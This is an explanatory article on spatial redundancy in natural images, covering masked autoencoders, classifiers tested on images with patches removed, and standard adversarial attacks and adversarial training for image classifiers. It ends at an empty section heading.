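# Spatial redundancy in natural images and the adversarial robustness of image classifiers

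## What spatial redundancy and adversarial perturbations are

Spatial redundancy is the overlap in information between different parts of an image. Someone who has seen half of a photograph can usually guess a good deal of the other half. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, limited in size and often too faint to see, that an attacker chooses so that an image classifier gives the wrong label. (An image classifier is a program, nowadays nearly always a neural network, that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list.)

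It is puzzling that classifiers can do without most of a picture, yet an invisible change to a complete picture can defeat them. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) blacked out randomly chosen squares in photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. With 80% of the content removed, one kind of network still classified about 60% of the photographs correctly. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered photographs that a well-known network, AlexNet, had classified correctly. The average change was less than two steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale of pixel values, and AlexNet labelled every altered photograph shown in the paper "ostrich".

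Those are different networks, eight years apart, but Szegedy and colleagues also found the contrast within one experiment. They added random noise to small images of handwritten digits, enough that a person could hardly read them, and accuracy fell to 51%. Changes about one sixteenth as large, computed against the network itself, brought accuracy to 0%. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to its effect, which depends heavily on who picks the change and what they know about the classifier.

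### Why neighbouring pixels resemble each other

Two adjacent pixels in a photograph most likely show the same object, such as a wall or a leaf, while distant pixels more often show different ones. A model by Ruderman, described in *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012), uses this to calculate how the correlation between two pixels depends on the distance between them. It treats an image as a pile of overlapping discs and assumes one correlation for points inside the same visible disc and another for points in different discs. If small discs outnumber large ones according to a suitable power law, the correlation between two pixels at distance q falls in proportion to q^(−η).

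The exponent η is small. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) gives 0.19 for Ruderman's photographs, so doubling the distance reduces the correlation by only about 12%. When Ruderman converted the same photographs to pure black and white, the exponent was 0.20. Similar scaling appears in very different collections of natural images, and the literature on it goes back to 1987, according to *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025). That paper attributes the scaling to the spread of object sizes, while others attribute it to near objects covering far ones. Under either explanation, each pixel shares information with its neighbours and, more weakly, with much of the rest of the image.

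Colour adds another kind of redundancy, since the red, green and blue values at a single point also tend to vary together. *Multiscaling and information content of natural color images* separates this chromatic redundancy from geometrical, or spatial, redundancy.

### Predictable pixels and recoverable labels

"Redundant" can mean two easily confused things. *Predictive redundancy* is the degree to which some pixels of an image can be predicted from the others. *Label redundancy* is the degree to which the image's class can be recovered from many different parts of it. An image can have one without the other, although they often occur together.

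In a photograph of a small bird in a large plain sky, divided into 196 equal squares, the bird might take up four. Almost all of the image is predictable, because a few squares of sky are enough to fill in the rest of the sky. But the label "bird" depends on the four bird squares, which can't be filled in from the sky. If someone removes half of the squares at random, the chance of losing all four bird squares is about 6%, so a classifier will usually have some of the bird left to work with. Someone who removes just those four squares removes all of the evidence for the label, even though they make up only 2% of the image.

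Suppose an artificial image, again of 196 squares, has an independent random pattern in each square and an overall tint that is reddish for one class and bluish for the other. One square can be used to predict only the tint of the next, so the image is close to unpredictable. But if the tint is strong, any single square is enough to determine the label, and the other 195 could be removed.

Real photographs lie between these. Naseer and colleagues used a separate network's attention pattern to estimate where the foreground object was, and they note that half of the foreground information may sit in a tenth of the pixels. An average over random removals hides this concentration, but an attacker can look for it.

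Both kinds of redundancy are properties of images, but whether a classifier withstands an attack also depends on how it uses the pixels. Suppose one classifier uses only the tint of the top-left square, and another takes a majority vote over all 196 squares. Both classify every unaltered tinted image correctly. If an attacker repaints the top-left square, the first classifier gets the image wrong, but the second doesn't change its answer because it uses the label redundancy across the squares.

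In *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) trained a network on images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, with 90% of the pixel values missing. It reached 81.1% accuracy on such images. They trained a second network to classify the same sparse images, but to assign equal probability to all ten classes when the remaining pixels carried slight random noise. That network reached 80.9%. The example is contrived, since only the second network was trained to react to the noise, but it shows that networks with similar accuracy can respond very differently to a small disturbance.

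Ordinary training favours any pattern that helps to predict the label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces adversarial vulnerability to patterns that predict well but that a tiny change can reverse. However, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes a further group of adversarial images that do not directly exploit such patterns.

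### Patches and vision transformers

Most of the experiments on missing image content use vision transformers, because these networks already process an image as square patches. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, a language-processing design that operates on a sequence of words, to a sequence of image patches. An image of height H and width W, cut into patches of P by P pixels, yields N = HW/P² patches. The usual image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, yields 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches.

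Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The network multiplies these by a learned matrix to get a vector, then adds another learned vector that marks the patch's position. It also places an extra vector, the class token, at the start of the sequence. The sequence then passes through layers of self-attention, in which every element takes in information from every other, with weights that depend on the content of both. After the last layer, the network predicts the label from the class token. The network uses patches partly to reduce computation, since the work in self-attention grows with the square of the sequence length. An image split into 196 patches gives about 38,000 pairs, whereas its 50,176 separate pixels would give about 2.5 billion.

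A convolutional network, the older standard design, slides small filters across the image. Each layer combines only neighbouring values, so the network combines distant parts of the image only after many layers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that locality and the two-dimensional grid are built into every layer of such a network. A vision transformer has little of this structure built in and must learn from data which patches are next to each other.

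The difference matters for masking, which means removing pixels or patches from the input. A transformer accepts sequences of different lengths, so an experimenter can leave patches out. Masked autoencoders, networks that learn by reconstructing the missing patches, rely on this. A convolutional network needs a full grid, so the removed pixels have to be replaced with something. If they are replaced with black, the input contains hard-edged black squares, which may never have appeared in training. Naseer and colleagues blacked out half of the patches for both kinds of network and measured 70% accuracy for a small transformer and 0.1% for a convolutional network of about the same size. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would also give 0.1%. Since half of each picture was still visible, that figure can't measure how much label information survived.

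### Attacks and their budgets

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual definition of an adversarial example. If a classifier labels an image x correctly, an adversarial example is any valid image z within a distance ε of x that it labels incorrectly. An *untargeted* attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a *targeted* attack must produce one particular wrong label, as in the ostrich experiment, which is harder. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, prefer targeted attacks on ImageNet because they consider mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman a minor error.

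The distance ε is the attacker's budget, and there are three common ways to measure it.

- **L0** counts how many pixels change, by any amount. Hosseini and colleagues allowed 3%, which is about 30 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image.
- **L2** is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses 0.5 for CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker could spend all of that on moving one colour value by half of its range, or spread it over all 3,072 values at a little over two steps of 255 each.
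- **L-infinity** limits the largest change to any single value and lets every value move. The standard figure for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 3% of the range, and for ImageNet it is 4/255, as *VanillaBench* (2026) lists them.

Blanking half of an image would exceed all three budgets many times over, but random masking chooses which pixels to remove without regard to the classifier. An adversarial attack makes a small change designed to fool the classifier, so the two are different tests rather than a weaker and a stronger version of the same one.

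How much label redundancy helps also depends on the attacker's budget. In the example of the tinted squares, an attacker who can change 3% of the pixels can repaint five whole squares, which isn't enough to change the classifier's majority vote. But if the tint shifts each colour value by only 4/255, up for one class and down for the other, an attacker with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 can reverse it in every square at once. All 196 squares then give the wrong label, so no way of counting the votes helps.

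### How researchers attack and train classifiers

The workhorse among attacks is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs the gradient of the loss, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is, and the gradient gives, for every pixel value, the direction of change that would make the loss larger. As Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use it under an L-infinity budget, it goes like this:

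1. Begin at a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient and move every pixel value one small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull any value that has left the budget back to the edge, and return to step 2.

*Adversarial training* puts this attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the worst loss within the budget small:

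min over θ of the average, over images x with labels y, of [ max over allowed changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

PGD approximates the inner maximum, and the network then trains on the altered images with their correct labels. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Mądry and colleagues reached a *clean accuracy* (on unaltered images) of 87.3% and a *robust accuracy* (on attacked ones) of 45.8%. The same network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training, so training on altered images lowered clean accuracy by about eight points.

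The same network that scored 45.8% against a 20-step attack scored 56.1% against a single-step attack. Robust accuracy always depends on the attack, and any measured value is an upper bound because a better attack can only lower it. Plain PGD can fail when a network is extremely confident, because the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein point out that multiplying a network's outputs by a large constant causes this without changing any of its decisions, so the network looks more robust than it is.

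Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the network's outputs. The third, FAB, also uses gradients, while the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and by more than 10% for 13 models. AutoAttack has since become the accepted test, and RobustBench uses it to rank models. *Auto-ART* (2026) examined ten models from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, and their robust accuracy at 8/255 ranged from 43.21% to 70.69%.

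A fixed set of attacks can't adequately test every defence. An *adaptive attack* is designed with full knowledge of the defence it targets. For example, if the defence drops pixels at random, the gradient from a single draw is misleading, so the attacker averages it over many draws, as Athalye and colleagues did against randomised defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen defences, all published with some attempt at an adaptive evaluation. They concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated and must be tailored to each defence. This is a reason for caution about any defence built on masking, for which the first reported robustness figure is often the highest.

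Experiments on redundancy and robustness test how much of an image a classifier can lose before it misclassifies the image, and whether this redundancy makes the classifier harder or easier to fool. Redundant pixels might let a classifier ignore the ones an attacker has changed, but they also give the attacker more values to change.

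## Reconstructing an image from a quarter of its patches

In *Predictability and redundancy of natural images* (1987), the vision scientist Daniel Kersten measured how well people can fill in missing pixels. He deleted some of the pixels from pictures of 128 by 128 pixels in 16 shades of grey, and had observers guess the shade of each missing one. The method goes back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who in 1951 estimated the redundancy of English by having people guess missing letters.

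The number of guesses gives an upper limit on the entropy, which is the average number of bits needed to specify a pixel once the rest of the picture is known. With 16 equally likely shades and no context, a pixel takes 4 bits. Suppose an observer is right on the first guess 70% of the time, on the second 20% and on the third 10%. The entropy of the guess counts is 1.16 bits, so the context supplies the other 2.84 bits, and the redundancy is 1 − 1.16/4, or 71%. A better guesser would need fewer guesses, so the true redundancy could be higher.

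In Kersten's eight pictures, redundancy ranged from 46% for dense foliage to 74% for a face. That leaves about 2.2 bits per pixel for the foliage and 1.0 for the face. When a picture was almost complete, a simple rule that predicts a pixel from its nearest neighbours did as well as the observers, since filling an isolated gap in a cheek, for example, takes no knowledge of faces. In noisy pictures, the rule did worse than the observers.

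An isolated gap is also the easiest to fill, so it overstates how much the whole image could be compressed. If two pixels predict each other, only one of them can be dropped. *New Estimate for the Redundancy of Natural Images* avoids this double counting by measuring how many bits a pixel shares with the pixels that come before it in a fixed scanning order, using progressively larger neighbourhoods.

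More recent estimates of redundancy use neural networks instead of human guesses. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a network that assigns a probability density to any image of 64 by 64 pixels. The more probable an image, the fewer bits an ideal code needs to store it. For ImageNet photographs at that size, they obtained an average of 3.36 bits per colour value, against 8 bits uncompressed, which makes the images at least 58% redundant. This figure isn't directly comparable with Kersten's, because it includes redundancy between colours, uses 256 levels instead of 16, and comes from shrunken photographs, where distant points end up next to each other. Two networks trained on separate sets of photographs gave nearly identical probabilities, so the result isn't due to memorised training images. The probabilities varied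 a lot with what was in the picture, as with the foliage and the face.

At 3.36 bits per value, a 64 by 64 photograph contains about 41,000 bits, while a label chosen from 1,000 classes contains at most 10 bits. Nearly everything that is hard to predict in a photograph is therefore irrelevant to classification. *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from experiments with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. It concludes that fine perceptual detail accounts for most of the total information and is largely the same from class to class.

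### How a masked autoencoder works

He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, gave a network a much harder version of Kersten's task. Instead of scattered pixels they removed whole patches, and they removed three quarters of them. Their masked autoencoder, or MAE, has two parts: an encoder, which turns the visible patches into vectors, and a decoder, which turns those vectors back into pixels. One training step on an image of 224 by 224 pixels goes like this:

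1. Cut the image into 196 patches and convert each one into a vector that includes its position, as in an ordinary vision transformer.
2. Shuffle the 196 vectors at random, keep 49 and discard the other 147.
3. Run the encoder, a large vision transformer, on those 49 vectors alone.
4. Add 147 copies of a *mask token*, a single learned vector that means "patch missing here". Undo the shuffle so that everything is back in its place, and add the positions again, because otherwise the 147 copies would be indistinguishable.
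5. Run the decoder, a smaller transformer, on all 196 vectors. Its last layer outputs 768 colour values for each patch.
6. Compare the output with the original on the 147 masked patches, and adjust both networks to reduce the error.

The error is the mean squared difference between predicted and true colour values:

loss = average over masked patches i and colour values j of (x̂ᵢⱼ − xᵢⱼ)²

Training uses no labels, and the mask changes every time an image is used. Leaving patches out also saves a lot of computation, because the encoder processes only a quarter of the patches and so compares one sixteenth as many pairs in self-attention. The decoder processes all 196 positions, but it has 8 layers to the encoder's 24 and needs only 9% as much computation per patch.

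After this pretraining, He and colleagues discarded the decoder and tested how well the encoder classified complete ImageNet photographs. In *linear probing*, they froze the encoder and trained a single linear layer on its output, which tests whether that output already makes the classes easy to distinguish. In *fine-tuning*, they trained the encoder further with labels. The standard version scored 73.5% with linear probing and 84.9% with fine-tuning, compared with 82.5% for the same network trained on labels from the start.

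He and colleagues also tried giving the mask tokens to the encoder, and linear-probing accuracy dropped to 59.6%. They attributed the drop to a mismatch, since three quarters of the encoder's input was placeholders in pretraining and none of it was afterwards. The convolutional network in the experiment by Naseer and colleagues had much the same problem with black squares.

### Why the best mask ratio is so high

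BERT, the language model that made this kind of pretraining popular, learned by filling in about 15% of the words in a text. Earlier attempts with images had masked 20% to 50% of each image. Kaiming He and colleagues tried a wide range of masking ratios and found that linear-probing accuracy climbed steadily from 54.6% to a peak of 73.5% when 75% of the patches were masked. Fine-tuning was less sensitive to the ratio and worked well anywhere from 40% to 80%.

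Their explanation is that images are redundant, while text is dense with information. Guessing a few missing words already takes some understanding of the sentence, but a missing patch can often be copied from the patches around it. This becomes harder as more of the image is masked. If each patch is missing with a probability of 15%, a missing patch away from the image's edge has lost all four patches adjoining its sides in about one in 2,000 cases. At 75%, this happens in about 32% of cases, and in 10% of cases all eight surrounding patches are missing, including the diagonal ones. At that ratio, the network can no longer get very far by extending nearby colours and lines.

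*Local Compositional Complexity* (2025) divides a compressed description of data into a meaningful part and a remainder, and defines information density as the meaningful part's share of the total length. By that measure, natural-language text is about 60 times as dense as real-world images. This fits the explanation, though the number depends heavily on the definition and doesn't imply any particular mask ratio.

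The pattern of the mask matters as well as its size. Kaiming He and colleagues compared random masks with masks that remove large blocks and with a regular grid that keeps one patch in every four.

| Mask pattern | Share masked | Fine-tuning accuracy | Linear-probing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75% | 84.9% | 73.5% |
| Blocks | 50% | 83.9% | 72.3% |
| Blocks | 75% | 82.8% | 63.9% |
| Regular grid | 75% | 84.0% | 66.0% |

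When the visible patches form a regular grid, every missing patch has a visible one close by. This makes the task easier, and the reconstructions were sharper than with random masks. But linear-probing accuracy was 7.5 points lower, so a network can get better at predicting pixels while learning less that is useful for classifying the object.

The 75% is the mask ratio that trained the best encoder with one patch size on one collection of images, not the share of a photograph that is redundant. Bisulco, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *From Linearity to Non-Linearity*, trained masked autoencoders on CIFAR-10 with various patch sizes and found that the best mask ratio fell as the patches got larger. They too saw that a lower reconstruction error did not imply higher classification accuracy.

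### What a reconstruction shows

When a masked autoencoder closely restores a missing region, the visible patches and what the network learned from other images must together have contained enough information to predict that region. A good reconstruction is therefore direct evidence of predictive redundancy, while a bad one is weaker evidence of its absence, because a better network might have succeeded.

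The squared error also determines what the network outputs when it can't be sure. Let x be a missing pixel value, v the visible patches and a the network's answer. Then

average of (x − a)² given v = variance of x given v + (mean of x given v − a)²

The network controls only the last term, which is smallest when a equals the mean. The best answer is therefore the average of the pixel's possible values, weighted by probability. Suppose a missing region is equally likely to be all black (0) or all white (1). Mid-grey (0.5) is never the true value, but answering it always gives a squared error of 0.25. Picking black or white at random gives an error of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, which averages 0.5.

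The same thing happens with grass, hair and other fine texture. The visible patches may show that there is grass but not where each blade is, and the average over all possible positions is a smooth green. This is why MAE reconstructions look blurred.

The alternative is to draw one complete filling at random from those that fit the visible pixels. Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems*, built a single model that can either compute the average filling or draw individual ones. A drawn filling can have crisp blades of grass, but if the draws follow the true probabilities, its expected squared error is exactly twice that of the average, as in the black-and-white example. Because a filling can look right and still be wrong in nearly every pixel, Zilberstein and colleagues scored the fillings with perceptual measures as well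 as squared error.

MAE reconstructions can be wrong in larger ways too. He and colleagues took a network trained with 75% of the patches masked and gave it images with even more missing. The outputs were plausible scenes that differed from the originals, and the researchers warn that the model may generate content that doesn't exist. They see something like reasoning in these outputs, since nobody could complete such objects merely by extending lines and textures. That seems a fair reading of the examples, but knowing what images typically contain doesn't establish what was in the missing patches.

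The difference can determine how an image is classified. In the earlier example of a small bird in a plain sky, a random 75% mask hides all four bird patches about 31% of the time. The natural reconstruction is then an empty sky, which is almost exactly right in 143 of the 147 masked patches. This reconstruction may have a low squared error even though it omits the bird.

### How masking selects long-range correlations

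A masked autoencoder is too complicated to solve on paper, so Bisulco and colleagues analysed a simplified one in which both encoder and decoder are linear, meaning that each only multiplies its input by a matrix. Let X be a table with one image per row, A the encoder matrix, B the decoder matrix, and R a random mask of zeros and ones that hides each patch with probability m. The objective is to make the reconstruction error small, averaged over masks:

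ℓ(A, B) = average over R of ‖X − (R ⊙ X)AB‖²

Here ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, which sets the masked pixels to zero. Unlike the real MAE, this version scores the visible patches as well as the masked ones. The average over masks works out exactly:

ℓ(A, B) = ‖X − (1 − m)XAB‖² + m(1 − m)‖GAB‖²

The first term is the ordinary reconstruction error. The second penalizes rebuilding a patch from its own pixels. Its matrix G contains only the correlations between pixels of the same patch (formally, GᵀG is XᵀX with every entry that links two different patches set to zero). The mask ratio sets the penalty's strength, and the patch size sets which correlations it covers.

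Two pixels are enough to see the effect. Let each be a patch of its own, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the correlation between them be 0.9. The network reconstructs the first pixel as a weighted sum of both, with a masked pixel counting as zero. (With two pixels and no compression, the best weights follow directly from the objective.)

| Mask ratio m | Weight on the pixel itself | Weight on its neighbour | Neighbour's weight relative to its own |
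|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

Without masking, the best strategy is to copy the pixel and ignore its neighbour, however strongly the two are correlated. Masking makes copying unreliable, so the correlation becomes useful. If the correlation were zero, the neighbour would not help predict the pixel, and the weights would be 1 on the pixel and 0 on the neighbour at every mask ratio. Bisulco and colleagues prove more generally that when no correlations cross patch borders, a linear masked autoencoder and an ordinary one have the same solutions.

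Real autoencoders also compress, so they can keep only some features of the image. Suppose C is XᵀX, the matrix of correlations between all pixels, and D is the same matrix with every entry between different patches set to zero. The best k features are the leading eigenvectors of C V⁻¹ C, where V = (1 − m)C + mD. At m = 0 this expression reduces to C, and the features are the principal components, the patterns that account for most of the variation in the images. As m grows, V approaches D, and V⁻¹ cancels the correlations within each patch, so the correlations between patches increasingly determine which features the network keeps.

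Bisulco and colleagues illustrated this with a ring of 32 pixels, each either −1 or 1, in which correlation falls off with distance (an Ising model, from the physics of magnets). They compressed the ring to six numbers. The ordinary autoencoder learned smooth waves of different frequencies. The masked autoencoder, with the ring divided into eight-pixel patches and half of the patches hidden, put most of its weight on the pixels at the patch borders, because those pixels best predict the neighboring patches.

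On CIFAR-10 photographs, the linear network drew on more distant pixels as the mask ratio or the patch size increased. Larger patches have this effect because masking one hides a pixel's close neighbours along with it, so the network has to rely on pixels further away. When the learned features were used to predict the output of filters of various widths, the mask ratio made little difference for narrow filters, but networks trained with high ratios did better on wide ones.

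The result carries over only partly to real masked autoencoders. When Bisulco and colleagues traced which input pixels influenced each output pixel in a vision transformer, larger patches again spread the influence more widely, but the mask ratio had a much weaker effect. The transformer also adapted to each image. In a photograph of a horse, it reconstructed one pixel using the shirt of the person beside the horse, a connection that fixed average correlations could not supply. The linear theory therefore explains why hiding patches pushes a network towards long-range structure, but not why 75% was the best ratio for He and colleagues.

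The analysis suggests a link between the two kinds of redundancy. A masked autoencoder favours features that appear in several patches, because only those help to predict what is missing. Bisulco and colleagues propose that this may be why the method helps with recognition, since many perception tasks depend on information that is repeated across the image. If information about the label is repeated in this way, the features the autoencoder favours will tend to include it. Bisulco and colleagues don't test this explanation directly.

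### Which patches reveal the most about the others

Random masking is equally likely to hide any patch, but some patches are more useful than others for predicting the rest of the image. A rooster's beak, for example, narrows down the rest of the picture more than a patch of the field behind it does. In *Collapse of Patches*, Guo, Mao and colleagues (2025) aimed to rank the patches of an image by how much they reduce uncertainty about the others.

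They began by training another autoencoder, which reconstructs one target patch at a time. For each target, the encoder takes all the other patches as input and gives each a weight between 0 and 1. The network then mixes random noise into the patches, a lot where the weight is near 0 and none where it is 1, and the decoder rebuilds the target from the result. During training, the weights moved towards 0 or 1, so each target came to depend on a limited set of patches.

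Guo and colleagues also added a training term that rewards the network for choosing different sets for different targets, so their finding that the sets differ partly reflects how the network was trained. But adding the term also cut the reconstruction loss from 8.39 to 1.57, which suggests that different patches need different evidence.

The weights for all targets form a network of dependencies, and Guo and colleagues ranked the patches in it with PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages. A patch scores high if many others depend on it, especially if those patches also score high. The scores r satisfy r = β + cPr, where P contains the dependencies, β is a starting score for each patch, and c, between 0 and 1, sets how much of a patch's score it passes on. The top-ranked patches tended to trace the outlines of the main objects, although the method uses no labels.

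The paper claims to prove that this order is optimal for reducing uncertainty, but the proof relies mostly on the assumption that the benefit of seeing a patch is approximately its PageRank score, regardless of which patches are already visible. This assumption fails when patches are redundant. Two nearly identical patches of a rooster's comb could both score high, but once the first is visible, the second adds almost no information.

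The practical gains were modest. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned an existing image generator, which builds a picture patch by patch in random order, to produce the high-ranked patches first. This improved its FID, a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones (lower is better), from 6.00 to 5.93. A version that started with the low-ranked patches scored 6.01. For classification, networks trained on partial images reached 70.6% accuracy with the best-ranked 22% of the patches and 67.3% with a random 22%. The ranking gained only 3.3 points even though computing it requires the whole image, so on average it matters fairly little which fifth of a photograph such a network is given.

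## Classifying images after random patches are removed

A classifier's accuracy on images with missing patches depends on how much is missing, what fills the gaps, and whether the network was trained on images with such gaps. This is why experiments that removed half of the patches from ImageNet photographs have produced accuracies as far apart as 0.1% and 79%.

### Blacking out patches

In 2021, Naseer and colleagues blacked out patches of images in experiments that set the pattern for later work. They tested the networks without retraining them on masked images. Their convolutional network was ResNet-50, a standard design with about 25 million weights. The transformers included DeiT, a family of models whose training relies heavily on randomly altered copies of the training photographs, a technique called augmentation.

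With half of the patches black, ResNet-50 did no better than guessing, while the accuracy of DeiT-B, a transformer with 86 million weights, fell only from 81.7% to 75.5%. With 90% black, which leaves about 20 patches visible, DeiT-B still scored 37%. The final features of a complete photograph and its half-black version also correlated more strongly in DeiT-B (0.77) than in ResNet-50 (0.13).

The black squares lined up exactly with the transformers' patches, which might have given the transformers an unfair advantage. Naseer and colleagues therefore shifted the masks off the patch grid and, in another test, removed single pixels. The transformers remained more accurate, though the largest one lost a good deal of accuracy when the masks were shifted. Their advantage shrank considerably when the researchers divided the image into only 16 large squares, probably because a few large holes can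 hide an object completely.

They also removed patches specifically from the foreground or the background. DeiT-B scored 68.1% and 71.3% in these tests, although the paper's caption is inconsistent about which score belongs to which test. Either way, hiding much of the object lowered DeiT-B's accuracy by at most 14 points.

### Tolerance and remaining information

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* why a score like ResNet-50's 0.1% is easy to misread. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.5% on these images, while new networks of the same design, trained from scratch on images altered in the same way, scored 63.5%.

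Testing an ordinary network on masked images measures its *tolerance*, or how well it classifies images despite the missing patches. Retraining gives a lower bound on how much information about the label is left, since a better network might extract more from the same pixels. The ordinary network's score of 0.5% is also a lower bound, but it is so weak that we can infer almost nothing about the images from it.

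Retraining also has a drawback, because it produces a different network. Someone who wants to know whether an installed camera system will cope with a dirty lens has to measure the tolerance of that system rather than of a retrained substitute.

Hooker and colleagues illustrated the difference with artificial data. Each example consists of 16 numbers:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

The label depends on whether z is positive. Only four entries of a are non-zero, so only four of the 16 numbers contain z. All 16 contain the disturbance η, which is usually much larger, plus a little independent noise ε. A linear classifier can use the twelve numbers without z to estimate η and subtract it from the other four. If the twelve are then deleted, the old weights no longer cancel η and accuracy drops quickly, even though all four numbers that contain z remain. A retrained classifier can cancel η by comparing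 those four with one another, and its accuracy held until the deletions reached them.

The retrained networks also show how much label redundancy varies between tasks. Hooker and colleagues repeated the experiment on Food-101, which contains photographs of dishes, and Birdsnap, which tests whether networks can tell bird species apart. They measured the accuracy of networks trained and tested at the same level of removal.

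| Random pixels removed | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| 10% | 72.7% | 80.7% | 60.1% |
| 50% | 69.1% | 75.8% | 51.1% |
| 90% | 63.5% | 68.4% | 38.1% |

With 90% of the pixels removed, the networks kept more than 80% of their original accuracy on ImageNet and Food-101, but only 57% on Birdsnap. Bird species often differ in small markings, which a sparse sample of pixels can miss.

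On ImageNet, removing the first 10% of the pixels lowered accuracy by 4.0 points, while removing another 80% lowered it by only 9.1 more. A random tenth of the pixels contains little information that neighbouring pixels lack, so part of the initial drop probably reflects the difficulty of classifying speckled images rather than lost information.

These results are for removing single pixels, and removing 90% of the patches is harsher. A tenth of the pixels in a 224 by 224 image is about 5,000, as many as in a whole 71 by 71 image. Because they are scattered over the whole scene and neighbouring pixels are similar, they give a coarse view of all of it. Keeping a tenth of the patches instead shows about 20 small squares sharply and leaves out everything between them.

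Retraining after removal has since become a common way to test methods that score how much each pixel contributes to a network's output. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) lists many studies that use it, but notes that researchers still disagree about which metric is best.

### When the mask acts as a signal

Black squares also add a pattern to the image. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out random patches and found that ResNet-50's wrong answers were concentrated in a few of the 1,000 classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". They called this effect *missingness bias*, meaning that the network's errors come from the filler instead of from what is left of the image.

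ResNet-50 quickly changed its answers even when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant patches first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, its new answers were mostly unrelated to the original object. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) found that blacking out random patches lowered ResNet-50's accuracy faster than blacking out the most important regions first. They explain that important regions tend to be contiguous, so masking them creates a less maze-like pattern.

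Naseer and colleagues shrank each photograph to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224 by 224 image. ResNet-50 scored 5.4%, and a transformer of similar size scored 62.9%. The objects' smaller size may account for some of ResNet-50's loss, but no part of the objects was missing.

Jain and colleagues left the removed patches out of the input of ViT-S, a small vision transformer, to avoid using any filler. Its predictions stayed spread over the classes, and when a prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. For example, with parts of a flatworm photograph masked, ViT-S still predicted "flatworm" or, at worst, "sea slug", while ResNet-50 predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on the mask. The researchers had trained both networks with the same basic augmentation, so DeiT's heavier augmentation can't explain the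 difference.

Retraining both networks with half of the patches missing from each training image made ResNet-50 far more stable under masking but hardly changed ViT-S.

The choice of filler also affects tools that use masking to explain a network's decisions. One such tool, LIME, hides regions of an image in turn and scores each region by its effect on the output. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight filler colours. For ResNet-50, the regions it selected with different colours agreed hardly more than randomly chosen regions would have.

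### Masking inside a convolutional network

Balasubramanian and Feizi designed *layer masking* to give convolutional networks something like the transformer's ability to skip patches, without retraining. The method applies the mask at every layer instead of only to the image. Before each convolution, it fills the masked positions beside the visible area with the average of their visible neighbours, and continues into the masked area until the filled strip is as wide as the filter, so that the filter doesn't run into an artificial edge. After the convolution, it marks an output as visible if any of its inputs was visible, and sets the other outputs to zero. Near the end of the network, where ResNet-50 averages its features over the whole image, the method averages only over the visible positions.

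With layer masking, ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy with up to half of the patches missing. The small transformer in the 2021 experiment scored about the same, while a network of ResNet-50's design scored 0.1%. Most of that gap therefore came from the black squares, not because convolutional networks can't classify half an image. Layer masking does benefit somewhat from predictive redundancy, since it fills the edge of each hole with a guess based on the surroundings.

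DeiT models tolerated missing patches better than ResNet-50 did, even with layer masking applied to ResNet-50. Training matters as well as architecture, because ResNet-50 lost much less accuracy when its training images included grey patches.

Even a neutral filler leaves the outline of the mask visible. If someone cuts a bird out of a photograph along its contour, the hole is bird-shaped, and a network can use that shape to recognise the bird. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that layer masking reduces a network's reliance on the mask's shape, but that training on masked images isn't enough to prevent it. An experiment that removes an object to test whether the background alone identifies it can therefore overestimate the background's contribution.

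### More recent measurements

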